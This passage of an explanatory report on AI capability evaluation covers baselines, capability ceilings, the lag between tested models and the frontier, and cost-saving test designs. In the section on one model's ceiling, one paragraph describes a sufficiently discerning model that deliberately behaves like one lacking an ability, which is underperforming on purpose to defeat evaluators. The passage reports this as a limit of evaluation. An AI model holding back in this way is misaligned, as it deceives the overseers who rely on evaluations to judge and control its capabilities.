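# Choosing baselines in AI capability evaluation, and how the choice moves estimates of what AI can do

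## What a baseline and a capability ceiling are

An AI capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence system can do, such as answering medical questions, repairing software or reviewing a contract. Developers run these tests to compare products, governments to judge risks, and researchers to follow progress. Most now cover large language models, programs that learn to predict text from enormous collections of it and can then do many kinds of work on request. The result is usually a number, and interpreting it requires a comparison. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, gives the example of a score of 10 per cent. Nobody can tell whether that is strong or poor without knowing how people or another system did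 on the same test.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) defines baselines as reference points for comparing systems or methods. People also use "baseline" more loosely, for the ordinary model an evaluator picks to find out how good AI is at something, with no comparison in mind. The two uses lead to different mistakes, so they need separate names. The tested system is the model, with its settings and tools, whose score is taken to represent what AI can do. The reference system is whatever the evaluator compares it with: another model, a person, or work done without AI.

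### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. A score is the number that rule produces, most often the percentage of tasks a system gets right. A prompt is the text that puts the task to the model. Tool use means the model can call on other software, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and carries it through a long task. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at something specific. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model attempts tasks and each success strengthens the behaviour that led to it. In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Elicitation is evaluators' term for all the work of getting the best performance out of a finished model.

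*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose model as one that its developers build without a specific task in mind. Evaluators can test a system built to screen job applicants on that task, but they have to choose what to test a general-purpose model on. The paper is about regulation, and it still counts a model as general-purpose after fine-tuning. This report separates the two because a fine-tuned model can score quite differently from the original. Here, a purpose-built system is any system that somebody has trained, tuned or engineered for one domain, often with a general-purpose model inside it.

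### The two jobs of a baseline

Suppose a researcher gives one chatbot 200 case histories, reports how often it names the right disease, and concludes that "AI" can or cannot diagnose patients. The researcher has treated one chatbot as representative of the whole technology. This is common. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited the abstracts of academic papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5 per cent state their conclusions about AI as a category rather than about the models tested. It describes a typical case, which is a composite rather than a real paper. A clinical study tests a small, cheap model with no reasoning mode, tools or web search, the abstract reports that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails". Using a weak model to represent AI makes the estimate of what AI can achieve too low.

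Suppose a company reports that its new diagnostic tool beats an existing model by 20 points. The existing model is the reference system, and the claim is about the difference between the two scores. If the company gave the existing model a careless prompt that lowered its score by 12 points, the true advantage is 8 points, because any points the reference system loses through poor handling are added to the apparent gain.

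The same weak model can make AI look worse in one paper and progress look faster in another, though it doesn't always do either. Gringras and Salahshoor note that a finding from a model behind the frontier, meaning the most capable model publicly available at the time, isn't necessarily wrong. An old model may fail at something that every newer model also fails at. Their audit measures how far published claims go beyond what the researchers tested, and only a new test can show whether a given claim is wrong.

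### Performance and competence

The gap between what a system does in a test and what it could do is an old problem in the study of minds. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker produces. People who know how to conjugate "swim" still sometimes say "swimmed". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines and illustrates it with two cases from psychology.

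Infants know that unsupported objects fall, but their poor control of their hands hides this knowledge. They drop their toys without seeming to expect a fall, yet when psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects floated without support, they stared longer at the floating ones. A test of language in chimpanzees had the opposite result. Chimpanzees brought up among English speakers do not learn to speak, and the shape of their vocal tract might explain that, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language instead. Nim learned some vocabulary but never acquired the grammar. This is better evidence of a limit on chimpanzees' language ability than the failure to speak, because the researchers had first removed the most likely other explanation.

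Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction between competence and performance so that it does not depend on a machine "knowing" anything. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely behaviour matches that standard in the test. Performance can overstate competence, as when a student cheats, or understate it, as when a student panics. A language model with the exam answers in its training data is like the student who cheats.

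Like the panicking student, a model can score below its ability for several reasons. One is that the test demands something beyond the ability being measured. To test grammar, an evaluator can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Comparing probabilities often gives better results, though both methods test the same grammar. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) found this pattern across four kinds of task, and the penalty for the more demanding method was largest in models with fewer parameters and less training data. Another reason is too little computation when answering. The same reasoning model can fail a hard mathematics problem when its working is limited to a short length and solve it when allowed more.

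Comparisons with people have the same problem. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, humans beat language models on deeply nested sentences, but the humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the question. When a later researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two errors people can make in such comparisons. One is to credit a model with human-like ability too readily on the basis of its output. The other is to dismiss an ability because it appears in an unfamiliar form, or to hold models to standards that people would not meet either.

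### The ceiling of one model

Nobody can observe competence under ideal conditions, and ideal conditions may cost more than anyone would pay. A capability ceiling is a more practical quantity: the best performance a system can reach within a stated budget. Let M be a model and B a budget of money, computing, time and attempts. Let S(M, B) be the collection of all set-ups of M that B can pay for, where a set-up is one combination of prompt, tools, scaffold, reasoning mode and any further training. Let μ(M, s) be the expected score of set-up s, that is, its average over endless repetitions on fresh tasks of the same kind. Then

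C(M, B) = max μ(M, s), over all s in S(M, B).

The ceiling C(M, B) is the maximum expected score over all set-ups within the budget B, so μ(M, s) ≤ C(M, B) for any such set-up an evaluator tries. If an evaluator tries four, with expected scores of 31, 44, 52 and 58, the ceiling is at least 58. These scores don't determine whether a fifth set-up would reach 59 or 90.

An evaluator sees only an observed score, which is μ plus noise. The expected score, μ, gives the lower bound, and the observed score only estimates it. A lucky run can score above the true ceiling, and the best of several runs is rather likely to be a lucky one. The tasks must also be fresh for the lower bound to hold. The International Network warns of models that score higher because they trained on a benchmark's contents, and of elicitation that overfits because the evaluator refines a prompt until it suits only the questions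 being tested. In both cases the score overstates how well the model would do on new tasks, so the lower bound fails.

Anything that can be done within a smaller budget can also be done within a larger one, so the ceiling C never falls as the budget B grows. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's own evaluation as a lower bound that outsiders can exceed with a better scaffold or more computing. A better scaffold with the same budget brings outsiders closer to the same ceiling, while more computing may raise the ceiling.

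It also follows that a failure shows less about the ceiling than a success. An expected score of 58 with one set-up proves that the ceiling is at least 58, but if the expected score is 5, an evaluator would have to rule out all other set-ups to conclude that the ceiling is low. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability at all, because later training, scaffolding or new ways of using a model may bring success where it failed before. This is right about proof but seems too strong about evidence, because a failure can still be informative, as Nim's was. When skilled people have spent months on the obvious remedies and the score has not moved, a much higher ceiling becomes less likely, though still possible.

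A capability ceiling is harder to estimate when the model itself holds back. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal argument that a sufficiently discerning model can behave exactly like one that lacks an ability. More elicitation effort does not help with such a model, though a more discerning evaluator might. Anyone who draws an upper bound from behaviour alone is therefore assuming that the model cooperates.

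### The ceiling of AI at a date

"What can this model do?" and "what can AI do?" have different answers. The ceiling of AI as a whole at date t is the highest ceiling among the models available then:

A(t, B) = max C(M, B), over all models M available at date t.

Purpose-built systems belong in this maximum, since most of them are elaborate set-ups of some general-purpose model. Specialised systems that contain no such model belong in it too. Each tested set-up gives a lower bound on C(M, B), which is itself a lower bound on A(t, B), so a single test of one chatbot can fall far below the quantity people want to know. The frontier model is usually the best first guess at which M attains the maximum, but it can be wrong, because rankings such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, order models by general ability rather than by ability at the task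 in hand.

A statement about what AI can do needs a date, because a better model may come out later. A sound statement about what one model can do with a given amount of computing stays true after that happens.

### Four scores, four conclusions

In this invented example, a benchmark of legal questions has a top score of 100 and noise small enough to ignore. A company has built a legal research system that can run on either of two general-purpose models, one older and one current.

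| | Older model | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model alone | 40 | 70 |
| Purpose-built system with that model inside | 65 | 80 |

A law professor tests the older model alone and reports that AI scores 40. The company compares its system, which scores 65, with the older model inside it, which scores 40, and announces that specialisation adds 25 points. A journalist compares the same system with the current chatbot, which scores 70, and reports that specialised tools do worse than general models. An evaluator runs the company's system on the current model and reports that AI can score at least 80.

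All four measured correctly. The professor's claim would be true with "at least" added, but not very useful. The company's 25-point gain from specialisation applies only to the older model; on the current one, the gain is 10 points. The journalist compared systems that differed in both design and model generation, and the difference in generation determined the result. When both systems use the same model, the purpose-built one scores higher each time. Only the last evaluator came close to measuring the ceiling of AI capability on this task, and the result of 80 is still a lower bound.

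The gain from the specialised system fell from 25 points to 10 partly because the newer model left fewer failures to fix. But the system also fixed a smaller share of them, 10 of 30 (33 per cent) compared with 25 of the older model's 60 (about 42 per cent). Some of what the company built presumably made up for weaknesses that the newer model no longer has. For the same reason, switching to the newer model adds 30 points without the legal system but only 15 with it, so it would be wrong to compare 80 with 40 and credit the whole 40-point difference to the model or the system alone.

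### When average performance is the better measure

A ceiling suits questions about possibility, such as whether anyone could misuse a model for a particular attack or whether there is a task AI still can't do. Many other decisions depend on typical performance. A law firm that wants to know how a tool will do next week, with the settings its staff will use, needs the expected score for that set-up and some idea of the spread. The International Network makes a similar distinction. An evaluator looking for an upper bound may revise the prompt between runs to reduce refusals and misunderstandings, while one measuring typical performance has to make sure that the results reflect how the model would perform in practice.

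*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which researchers at Princeton sent to the US standards agency, argues for measuring reliability separately from accuracy. An agent, meaning a model that acts through many steps with tools, may succeed on 70 per cent of its attempts at a task and still fail on any given one. Two equally accurate agents can differ in a way that matters a great deal to an employer, because people can take over the tasks an agent fails on only if it fails on the same kinds each time. Accuracy of 90 per cent might be enough for an assistant whose work a person checks but far too low for a system that runs unattended. Across 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, the researchers found that accuracy climbed steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only marginally. They call the findings preliminary, and the models are now a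 year old or more, but nothing in the findings suggests that a model with a high capability ceiling will also be reliable.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a made-up case to show how an average pass rate can hide the difference between what a model can do and what it does reliably. A model gets four attempts at each of ten tasks. If it solves six tasks every time and the other four never, its pass rate is 60 per cent. The pass rate is also 60 per cent if the model solves nine tasks at least once but none on all four attempts, with 24 successes in the 40 attempts. In the second case the model can do nine tasks rather than six, but it can't be relied on to do any of them.

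### Scores and theories of capability

The formulas above take for granted that a higher score means more capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, object that a score is only data from which an evaluator infers capability, and that the inference needs a stated theory of how ability produces answers. Nearly all benchmarks rely on one without mentioning it. Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, holds that

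φ = θ + ε,

where φ is the observed score, θ the true score, and ε a random error that averages to zero and has nothing to do with ability. Capability is then simply the average over the questions. Item response theory, the basis of many modern school tests, also takes the difficulty of each question into account, so two models with the same percentage can come out with different abilities. Other theories divide ability into skills. The sum 3 + 4 − 1 needs both addition and subtraction, and a wrong answer may reflect the lack of either.

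These theories grew up around human test-takers, whose slips are roughly random. With language models, Jo and Wilson argue, much of the error is systematic, and they extend the formula for each question i:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ.

Here s is the shift from the wording of the question, r the shift from settings such as the amount of randomness in the output, and g the shift from context, including any standing instructions. An evaluator who repeats the same set-up a thousand times will average away ε but keep all the other terms. Jo and Wilson assume that the wording shifts cancel out over all the natural ways of putting a question, and they average over many rewordings. An evaluator estimating the ceiling instead looks for the wording and settings that make the total largest. Both methods are legitimate, but they will give different numbers for the same model.

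To find out how much the theory matters, they ran seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks and analysed the answers under four theories. Classical and item response theory mostly gave the same order of models but different distances between them. Item response theory separated models with indistinguishable average accuracy. It also gave one Qwen model a lower rating on one of two tasks where its accuracy was equal, because that task's questions were easier. Two skill-based theories produced markedly different social reasoning scores from the same answers, because only one of them allowed failures to be attributed to missing world knowledge. The evidence that theory changes the size of a gap is therefore better than the evidence that it changes which model ranks first. In the legal example, the ranking of the four systems would probably stay the same under a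 different theory, but the comparison of 25 points with 10 might change, because a point near the top of the scale may stand for harder questions than one near the middle.

Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another plausible theory. They anticipate the reply that benchmarks are engineering tools, useful because they are quick and simple, and that developers can tolerate some vagueness about what a benchmark measures. That reply is persuasive when a company is choosing between two versions of its own model, but much less so when the score is used outside the company as a claim about what AI can do.

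## Choosing which model to test: age and tier

A model can be too old or too low-tier to support a claim about AI. Models become outdated quickly because developers release better ones every few months. A model's tier is its place in its developer's range. Most developers sell a large, expensive model alongside smaller, cheaper ones with names like "mini" or "Flash", and the smaller ones are weaker even when new.

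In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far academic research trails the frontier in both model age and tier. They published the audit in May 2026 and replaced its figures in a September revision.

### How the audit works

They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with words such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and found 112,303. They kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. These papers cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and many come from other fields. Because there were too many to read closely, they used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to extract the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers for which it was available. Two people coded a sample by hand as a check.

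For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor took one main model and subtracted its general ability score from that of the best model publicly available on the day of the test. If a paper tested several models, they used the most capable one, which favours the researchers by making the gap as small as possible. This fixed rule also removes the need to judge which model is the main one. The two human coders had agreed on that in only 72 per cent of the papers they both included, below the standard set in advance.

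### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

The ability score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. A single benchmark is a poor yardstick over several years, because old models score near zero on hard benchmarks and new ones near 100 per cent on easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out how the index combines many benchmarks. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

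score(m, b) = σ(slope(b) × (ability(m) − difficulty(b))),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and the slope is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score about 88 per cent, and a model one unit below it about 12.

Ho and colleagues fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can therefore be placed on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful, so a score of 140 doesn't by itself show what a model can do.

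A single score can't show which tasks a model is good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, than their general ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The index is least suited to purpose-built systems, a limitation Epoch AI itself warns of. It draws on benchmarks of coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing, so a system tuned for contract review may score low and still be the best available at contract review.

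Purpose-built systems hardly appear in the audit. Of the 12,668 main models with an ECI score, 11 are coding specialists and none is a clinical, legal or educational specialist. Almost 6,000 papers drop out of the comparison, nearly all because no model they list has an ECI score. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore measured the distance to the best general-purpose model. Where a purpose-built system does better than that model on a task, the distance to the best AI performance is larger.

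The index also uses each model's best score across settings, such as levels of reasoning effort. So when a paper tested a model on weak settings, the ECI gap doesn't include the performance the model lost as a result.

### The size of the gap

The median paper tested a model 10.45 ECI points below the frontier. The middle half of papers tested models 1.12 to 16.72 points below it, and 17 per cent tested the frontier model itself.

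A gap of 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), which are a major version and a tier apart. It is a little less than the typical gain from a new generation within one tier. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9.92 points higher than Claude 3 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11.72 points higher than Claude Opus 4. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so the median paper's model was about ten months behind the frontier when it was tested, not counting any delay in publication.

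That figure depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18.4 per cent of full texts state when the test took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83, because the frontier was lower at the earlier date. Among the 746 papers that state a test date and have a scored model, the median is 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. These papers aren't a random sample. Medical papers state their dates far more often than coding papers do, and researchers who record the date may also choose the model more carefully. Still, 3.52 is the only estimate that uses no assumed dates, and it is a third of the headline figure.

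Vague model names add to the uncertainty. In 1,897 papers the main model is identified only as "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. The full text of 189 of these papers names a specific OpenAI model, and the assumption overstated the gap in 119 of them and understated it in none. Correcting those papers doesn't change the overall median. But if every bare "ChatGPT" meant the best model available to any ChatGPT user at the time, the median would fall to 2.21. So the typical paper almost certainly trails the frontier, but the gap could be anywhere from a couple of points to about 15.

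The gap between the models researchers test and the frontier grows by 4.07 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.75 to 4.45. Researchers move to newer models, but the frontier moves faster, so the gap widens at about a third of the frontier's speed. The median gap fell from 12.63 points for papers published in 2023 to 2.21 for 2024, then rose to 14.01 from 2025 on. It probably fell in 2024 because GPT-4, the most common main model that year, was still close to the frontier on the assumed test dates. The median also differs by field and outlet. It is 3.09 in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education, and 2.91 for arXiv preprints compared with 12.63 for journal articles.

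### The tier gap

To isolate the effect of tier, Gringras and Salahshoor looked for papers that tested a main model for which the same family included a model with a higher ECI score. The higher-scoring model had to be available on the test date and released within 90 days of the one tested. They found 4,014 such papers, and the median gap between the two models was 12.63 ECI points.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. A paper only enters the comparison if a stronger sibling exists, so every gap is positive by construction. The result therefore shows how much weaker the model was when researchers picked the weaker sibling, but not whether they tend to pick it. The median gap is also sensitive to GPT-4's release date and to the choice of ability scale. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the database are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates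 GPT-4 one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the window and lowers the median to 8.54. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the median is zero. A small sibling can clearly be a generation weaker than the large one, but an evaluator should look up the gap for the particular pair.

### What papers leave out

A reader could account for the use of an old or small model if the paper described the test fully, but few papers do. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2 per cent of abstracts and 21.2 per cent of full texts state whether it was on. Only 5.6 per cent of full texts on models that can use tools state whether the model had access to any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 report every setting that applied.

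Conclusions are getting broader, and the odds that an abstract generalises to AI as a category rise by about 23 per cent with each year of publication. An estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts do so overall, but this figure is less certain than the trend. It is 50.2 per cent with one human coder's labels as the standard and 58.6 per cent with the other's.

Gringras and Salahshoor also counted papers that combine three faults: a model at least 12 points behind, weak or undisclosed settings, and a conclusion about AI in general with no human comparison. In the four fields where they expected a human comparison, 8.9 per cent of papers have all three. The share rises to 36.8 per cent if either a general conclusion or a missing human comparison counts as the third fault.

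### Medicine, measured by calendar time

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measures the lag in time instead of ability. The researchers collected 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of medical research. They counted the quarters between the release of the newest model family a study names and the study's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters to 6.08, or from about four months to eighteen. If researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, it would have reached 10.92 quarters. This measure includes time spent in peer review, which Gringras and Salahshoor tried to exclude, so the two results support each other in direction but not in size.

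Randomised trials, the design that doctors trust most, tested older models than any other type of original research. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints. Half of the trials specified the version they had tested. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the choice of model explains this lag more than slow research does. Of the trials that named a model, 62 per cent had tested a family that its developer no longer updates, compared with 16 per cent of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, the lag was no longer for trials than for other designs.

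Excluding discontinued model families weakens this argument because it also removes some of the effect of slowness. If a trial takes two years, its model is more likely to be discontinued before the results are published. Also, only 22 trials tested a family still in development. But researchers' choice of model surely plays some part, since a randomised trial doesn't have to use GPT-3.5.

Purpose-built models are nearly absent here too. Those made for biomedicine account for 1.63 per cent of all mentions and never exceeded 2.6 per cent in any quarter, so almost all the medical evidence on language models comes from general-purpose ones.

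### From 80.8 per cent to 9.9

Old models, low tiers and bare settings often come together, and Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how the losses could compound on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair faults in real software. They start from the 80.8 per cent that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at its maximum reasoning setting, averaged over 25 trials, and apply nine downgrades. Each leaves a fraction of the previous score, and the nine fractions multiply to about 0.123, which lowers the score to 9.9 per cent. The running scores below come from multiplying the fractions in order.

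| Downgrade | Fraction kept | Score afterwards | Model change in the same step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 80.8 | – | Measured |
| Reasoning | 0.90 | 72.7 | Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 | Measured |
| Tier | 0.88 | 64.0 | Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Measured |
| Scaffold | 0.53 | 33.9 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet | Measured |
| Tools | 0.69 | 23.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o | Interpolated |
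| Five further downgrades together | about 0.42 | 9.9 | – | Interpolated |

The drop from 80.8 to about 34 per cent is based on published scores from the same benchmark. The lower figures are estimates from the nearest comparison available, and no one has tested a system at the bottom of the table.

Even the measured steps don't isolate the factors they are named after. The reasoning step also replaces Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4, so an unknown part of the 10 per cent loss comes from age. The scaffold step, which shows the largest loss, also goes back a model generation. The tools step compares two developers' models in the same scaffold, rather than one model with and without tools. An evaluator therefore can't use the table to choose between a newer model and a better scaffold.

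Multiplying the fractions also assumes that the losses are independent. They probably overlap, because a model without a scaffold has less use for tools and so loses less when they are removed. If the losses do overlap, 9.9 is too low. Gringras and Salahshoor present the example as an illustration, and it does show that small losses compound. Nine losses of 10 per cent each would leave 39 per cent of the original score.

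### What happens when somebody tests again

A study isn't necessarily wrong because it tested a model behind the frontier, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any studies. They did check whether papers with negative conclusions tested models further from the frontier than papers with positive ones, which would have suggested that old models were the reason for much of the pessimism about AI. Papers with negative conclusions instead tested models slightly closer to the frontier, with a difference of −0.29 points and an interval from −0.79 to 0.20. The expected pattern appeared among journal articles, but the reverse appeared among arXiv preprints. Where researchers have put newer models through the same test, the results have been mixed.

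Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose a great deal as newer models were tested. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, each with its original brief and the work a professional had delivered. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Eight months later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its successor, Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

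Mazeika and colleagues fixed the projects and the standard of judging but not the agent's software, so each score belongs to a model together with whatever its testers built around it. The record before Fable 5, for example, was 4.17 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 inside a framework called Claude Cowork. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent therefore can't be attributed to newer models alone. It is still meaningful as a rise in what AI systems can achieve, provided that Anthropic used the same projects and equally strict judges, because each score is a lower bound on the best that AI could achieve at its date. That condition is more likely to hold for the 16.1 per cent figure, which comes from the benchmark's own developers. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the same method, in which human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's.

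Anthropic's announcement also gives about 21 per cent for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both are strong, recent models, but an evaluator who had picked either one would have reported half of what was possible.

On clinical evidence questions a far better model made little difference. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, had GPT-4o write questions from about 8,500 abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which summarise the research on a medical treatment. They then put the questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. They describe GPT-5's advantage as 2 to 6 per cent, though their scores give slightly more at the top end:

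| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the question | 60.3% | 67.8% | 7.5 |
| Spotting conflicts between types of study | 57.0% | 59.1% | 2.1 |
| Rating the quality of the evidence | 32.1% | 38.8% | 6.7 |

On the unscaled version of the index that Ho and colleagues published, GPT-4o-mini has an ability of 1.66 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65. The frontier gained about 0.55 a year, so GPT-5 was nearly two years of progress ahead. The gap was perhaps a little smaller in Wang and Chen's test, which ran GPT-5 at medium effort. Using GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o-mini raised the score there by 7.5 points.

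This is probably because the questions depend on knowing what a particular review concluded. When Wang and Chen gave GPT-4o-mini up to three related PubMed abstracts, excluding the source review, its accuracy rose by 19.6 points to 79.9 per cent, well above GPT-5 without any abstracts. Given the right abstract, GPT-4o-mini reached 91.6 per cent. Labels also affect scores. In a manual check of 100 questions, 86 were fully consistent with the review, so even a perfect system would lose some points.

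The gap also varies widely by topic, even though the average is small. GPT-5 led by 18 points on both neonatal care and wounds, and trailed by 2 on rheumatology. Someone who tested only the cheap model would have estimated AI's ability in the field as a whole about right, but greatly underestimated it on neonatal care.

Even the most capable models can fail. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. This negative finding is stronger evidence than the same finding from a small model, because it is harder to argue that the models tested were too weak.

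### Choosing a model when money is short

Frontier models can be expensive to test. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 and took an average of 45 minutes per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. At that rate, a 500-task benchmark would cost $13,270. Short questions cost much less, but many academic groups still can't afford a full run.

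The choice of model should depend on the claim being tested. A hospital that wants to know whether its current chatbot is safe has to test that chatbot, however old it is, and a company choosing a cheap model for a simple job should test cheap models. Only claims about what AI can or can't do require testing frontier models.

For such a claim, the evaluator should draw up a shortlist as late as possible before testing. It should include two or three models from the top of a general ranking such as ECI, the leader on the public benchmark closest to the task, and any system built for the job. Price and tier names are poor guides. Claude Opus 5 was cheaper than Claude Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A trial of about 20 randomly chosen tasks on each candidate will show what a task costs and whether one model is far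 ahead, as Fable 5.2 was on the freelance projects, but it won't separate models that perform similarly.

An evaluator can spend the budget on running a cheap model on every task and the best candidate, a frontier model, on a random subsample. Suppose there are 500 tasks and the cheap model solves 300, or 60 per cent. The evaluator then runs the frontier model on 100 tasks drawn at random. Suppose both models solve 55 of these, only the frontier model solves 25, only the cheap model solves 5, and neither solves 15. The frontier model's score is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 72 to 88.

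Because both models did the same tasks, the evaluator can estimate the gap directly. If b is the number that only the frontier model solved, c the number that only the cheap model solved, and n the size of the subsample, then

gap = (b − c)/n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

Here the gap is 20 points and the standard error is 5.1, so the interval runs from about 10 to 30 points. At O'Shei's price the subsample costs $2,654, a fifth of the full run. The full run on the cheap model is still useful because it has enough tasks in each topic to show where the failures are.

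Giving the frontier model only the tasks that the cheap one failed saves more, but can overstate the frontier model's score. In the example, this would find the 25 gains but miss the 5 losses, giving an estimate of 85 per cent instead of 80. Wang and Chen's results for GPT-5 with added abstracts have this problem, since they extrapolated them from 500 questions that GPT-5 had already got wrong. Their figure of 75.2 per cent with PubMed abstracts cannot be fairly compared with GPT-4o-mini's 79.9. An evaluator who wants to concentrate on failures can sample them more heavily, as long as the sample includes some successes and each group is weighted by its share of the full set.

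If the frontier model fails on the subsample much as the cheap one did, the evaluator can reasonably make a broader negative claim, at least for the settings used. If it does much better, any claim about AI has to be based on the subsample, because the full run describes only the cheap model. When even 100 tasks are too many, 30 are better than none, though the confidence interval will be wide. Without a frontier result, the evaluator should draw conclusions only about the named model.

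Evaluators need to record the exact model version when they run the test, as it appears in the developer's interface, along with the date and the reasoning setting. The version is hard to recover later, as the papers that name only "ChatGPT" show. Gringras and Salahshoor's proposed reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, covers these details.

For long studies, Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that a trial should either specify the newest model available when the researchers register the protocol or treat the model as replaceable. Replacing it midway complicates the statistics, because patients before and after the change have received different treatments. An easier option is to keep the same model throughout the trial and rerun the subsample on the current frontier model just before publication.

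## Choosing between a general-purpose model and a purpose-built system

An evaluator who tests only the frontier general-purpose model will underestimate what AI can do if somebody has built a better system for the task. Testing only the purpose-built system can also lead to an underestimate, because a newer general-purpose model may have overtaken it since its last update.

### What builders add, and how they lose the advantage

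The most obvious addition is data. Mantic, a British start-up that forecasts world events, gives its AI paywalled datasets, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Builders can also train a model further on examples from the domain, or connect it to tools that an ordinary chatbot lacks. Some change the interface, the form in which the system receives a task and returns an answer. Others add search, so the system produces many candidate answers and picks among them.

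A narrow task often also has a clear reward signal, because a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on such a signal for one type of computer security task. It succeeded 95.8 per cent of the time, about as often as Anthropic's far larger Claude Opus, at less than a hundredth of the running cost. Specialisation in this case greatly reduced the cost of a high score but did little to raise the score, so it matters most to estimates of the best AI can do when the budget is small.

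Optimising a system against a poor signal can make it worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes an analysis by the forecasting website Metaculus, which had optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 to agree with the forecasts of the site's users. In a live tournament, the optimised version averaged 2.76 points per question, while the original averaged 4.71.

The gain from specialisation is a difference between two expected scores of the same model M:

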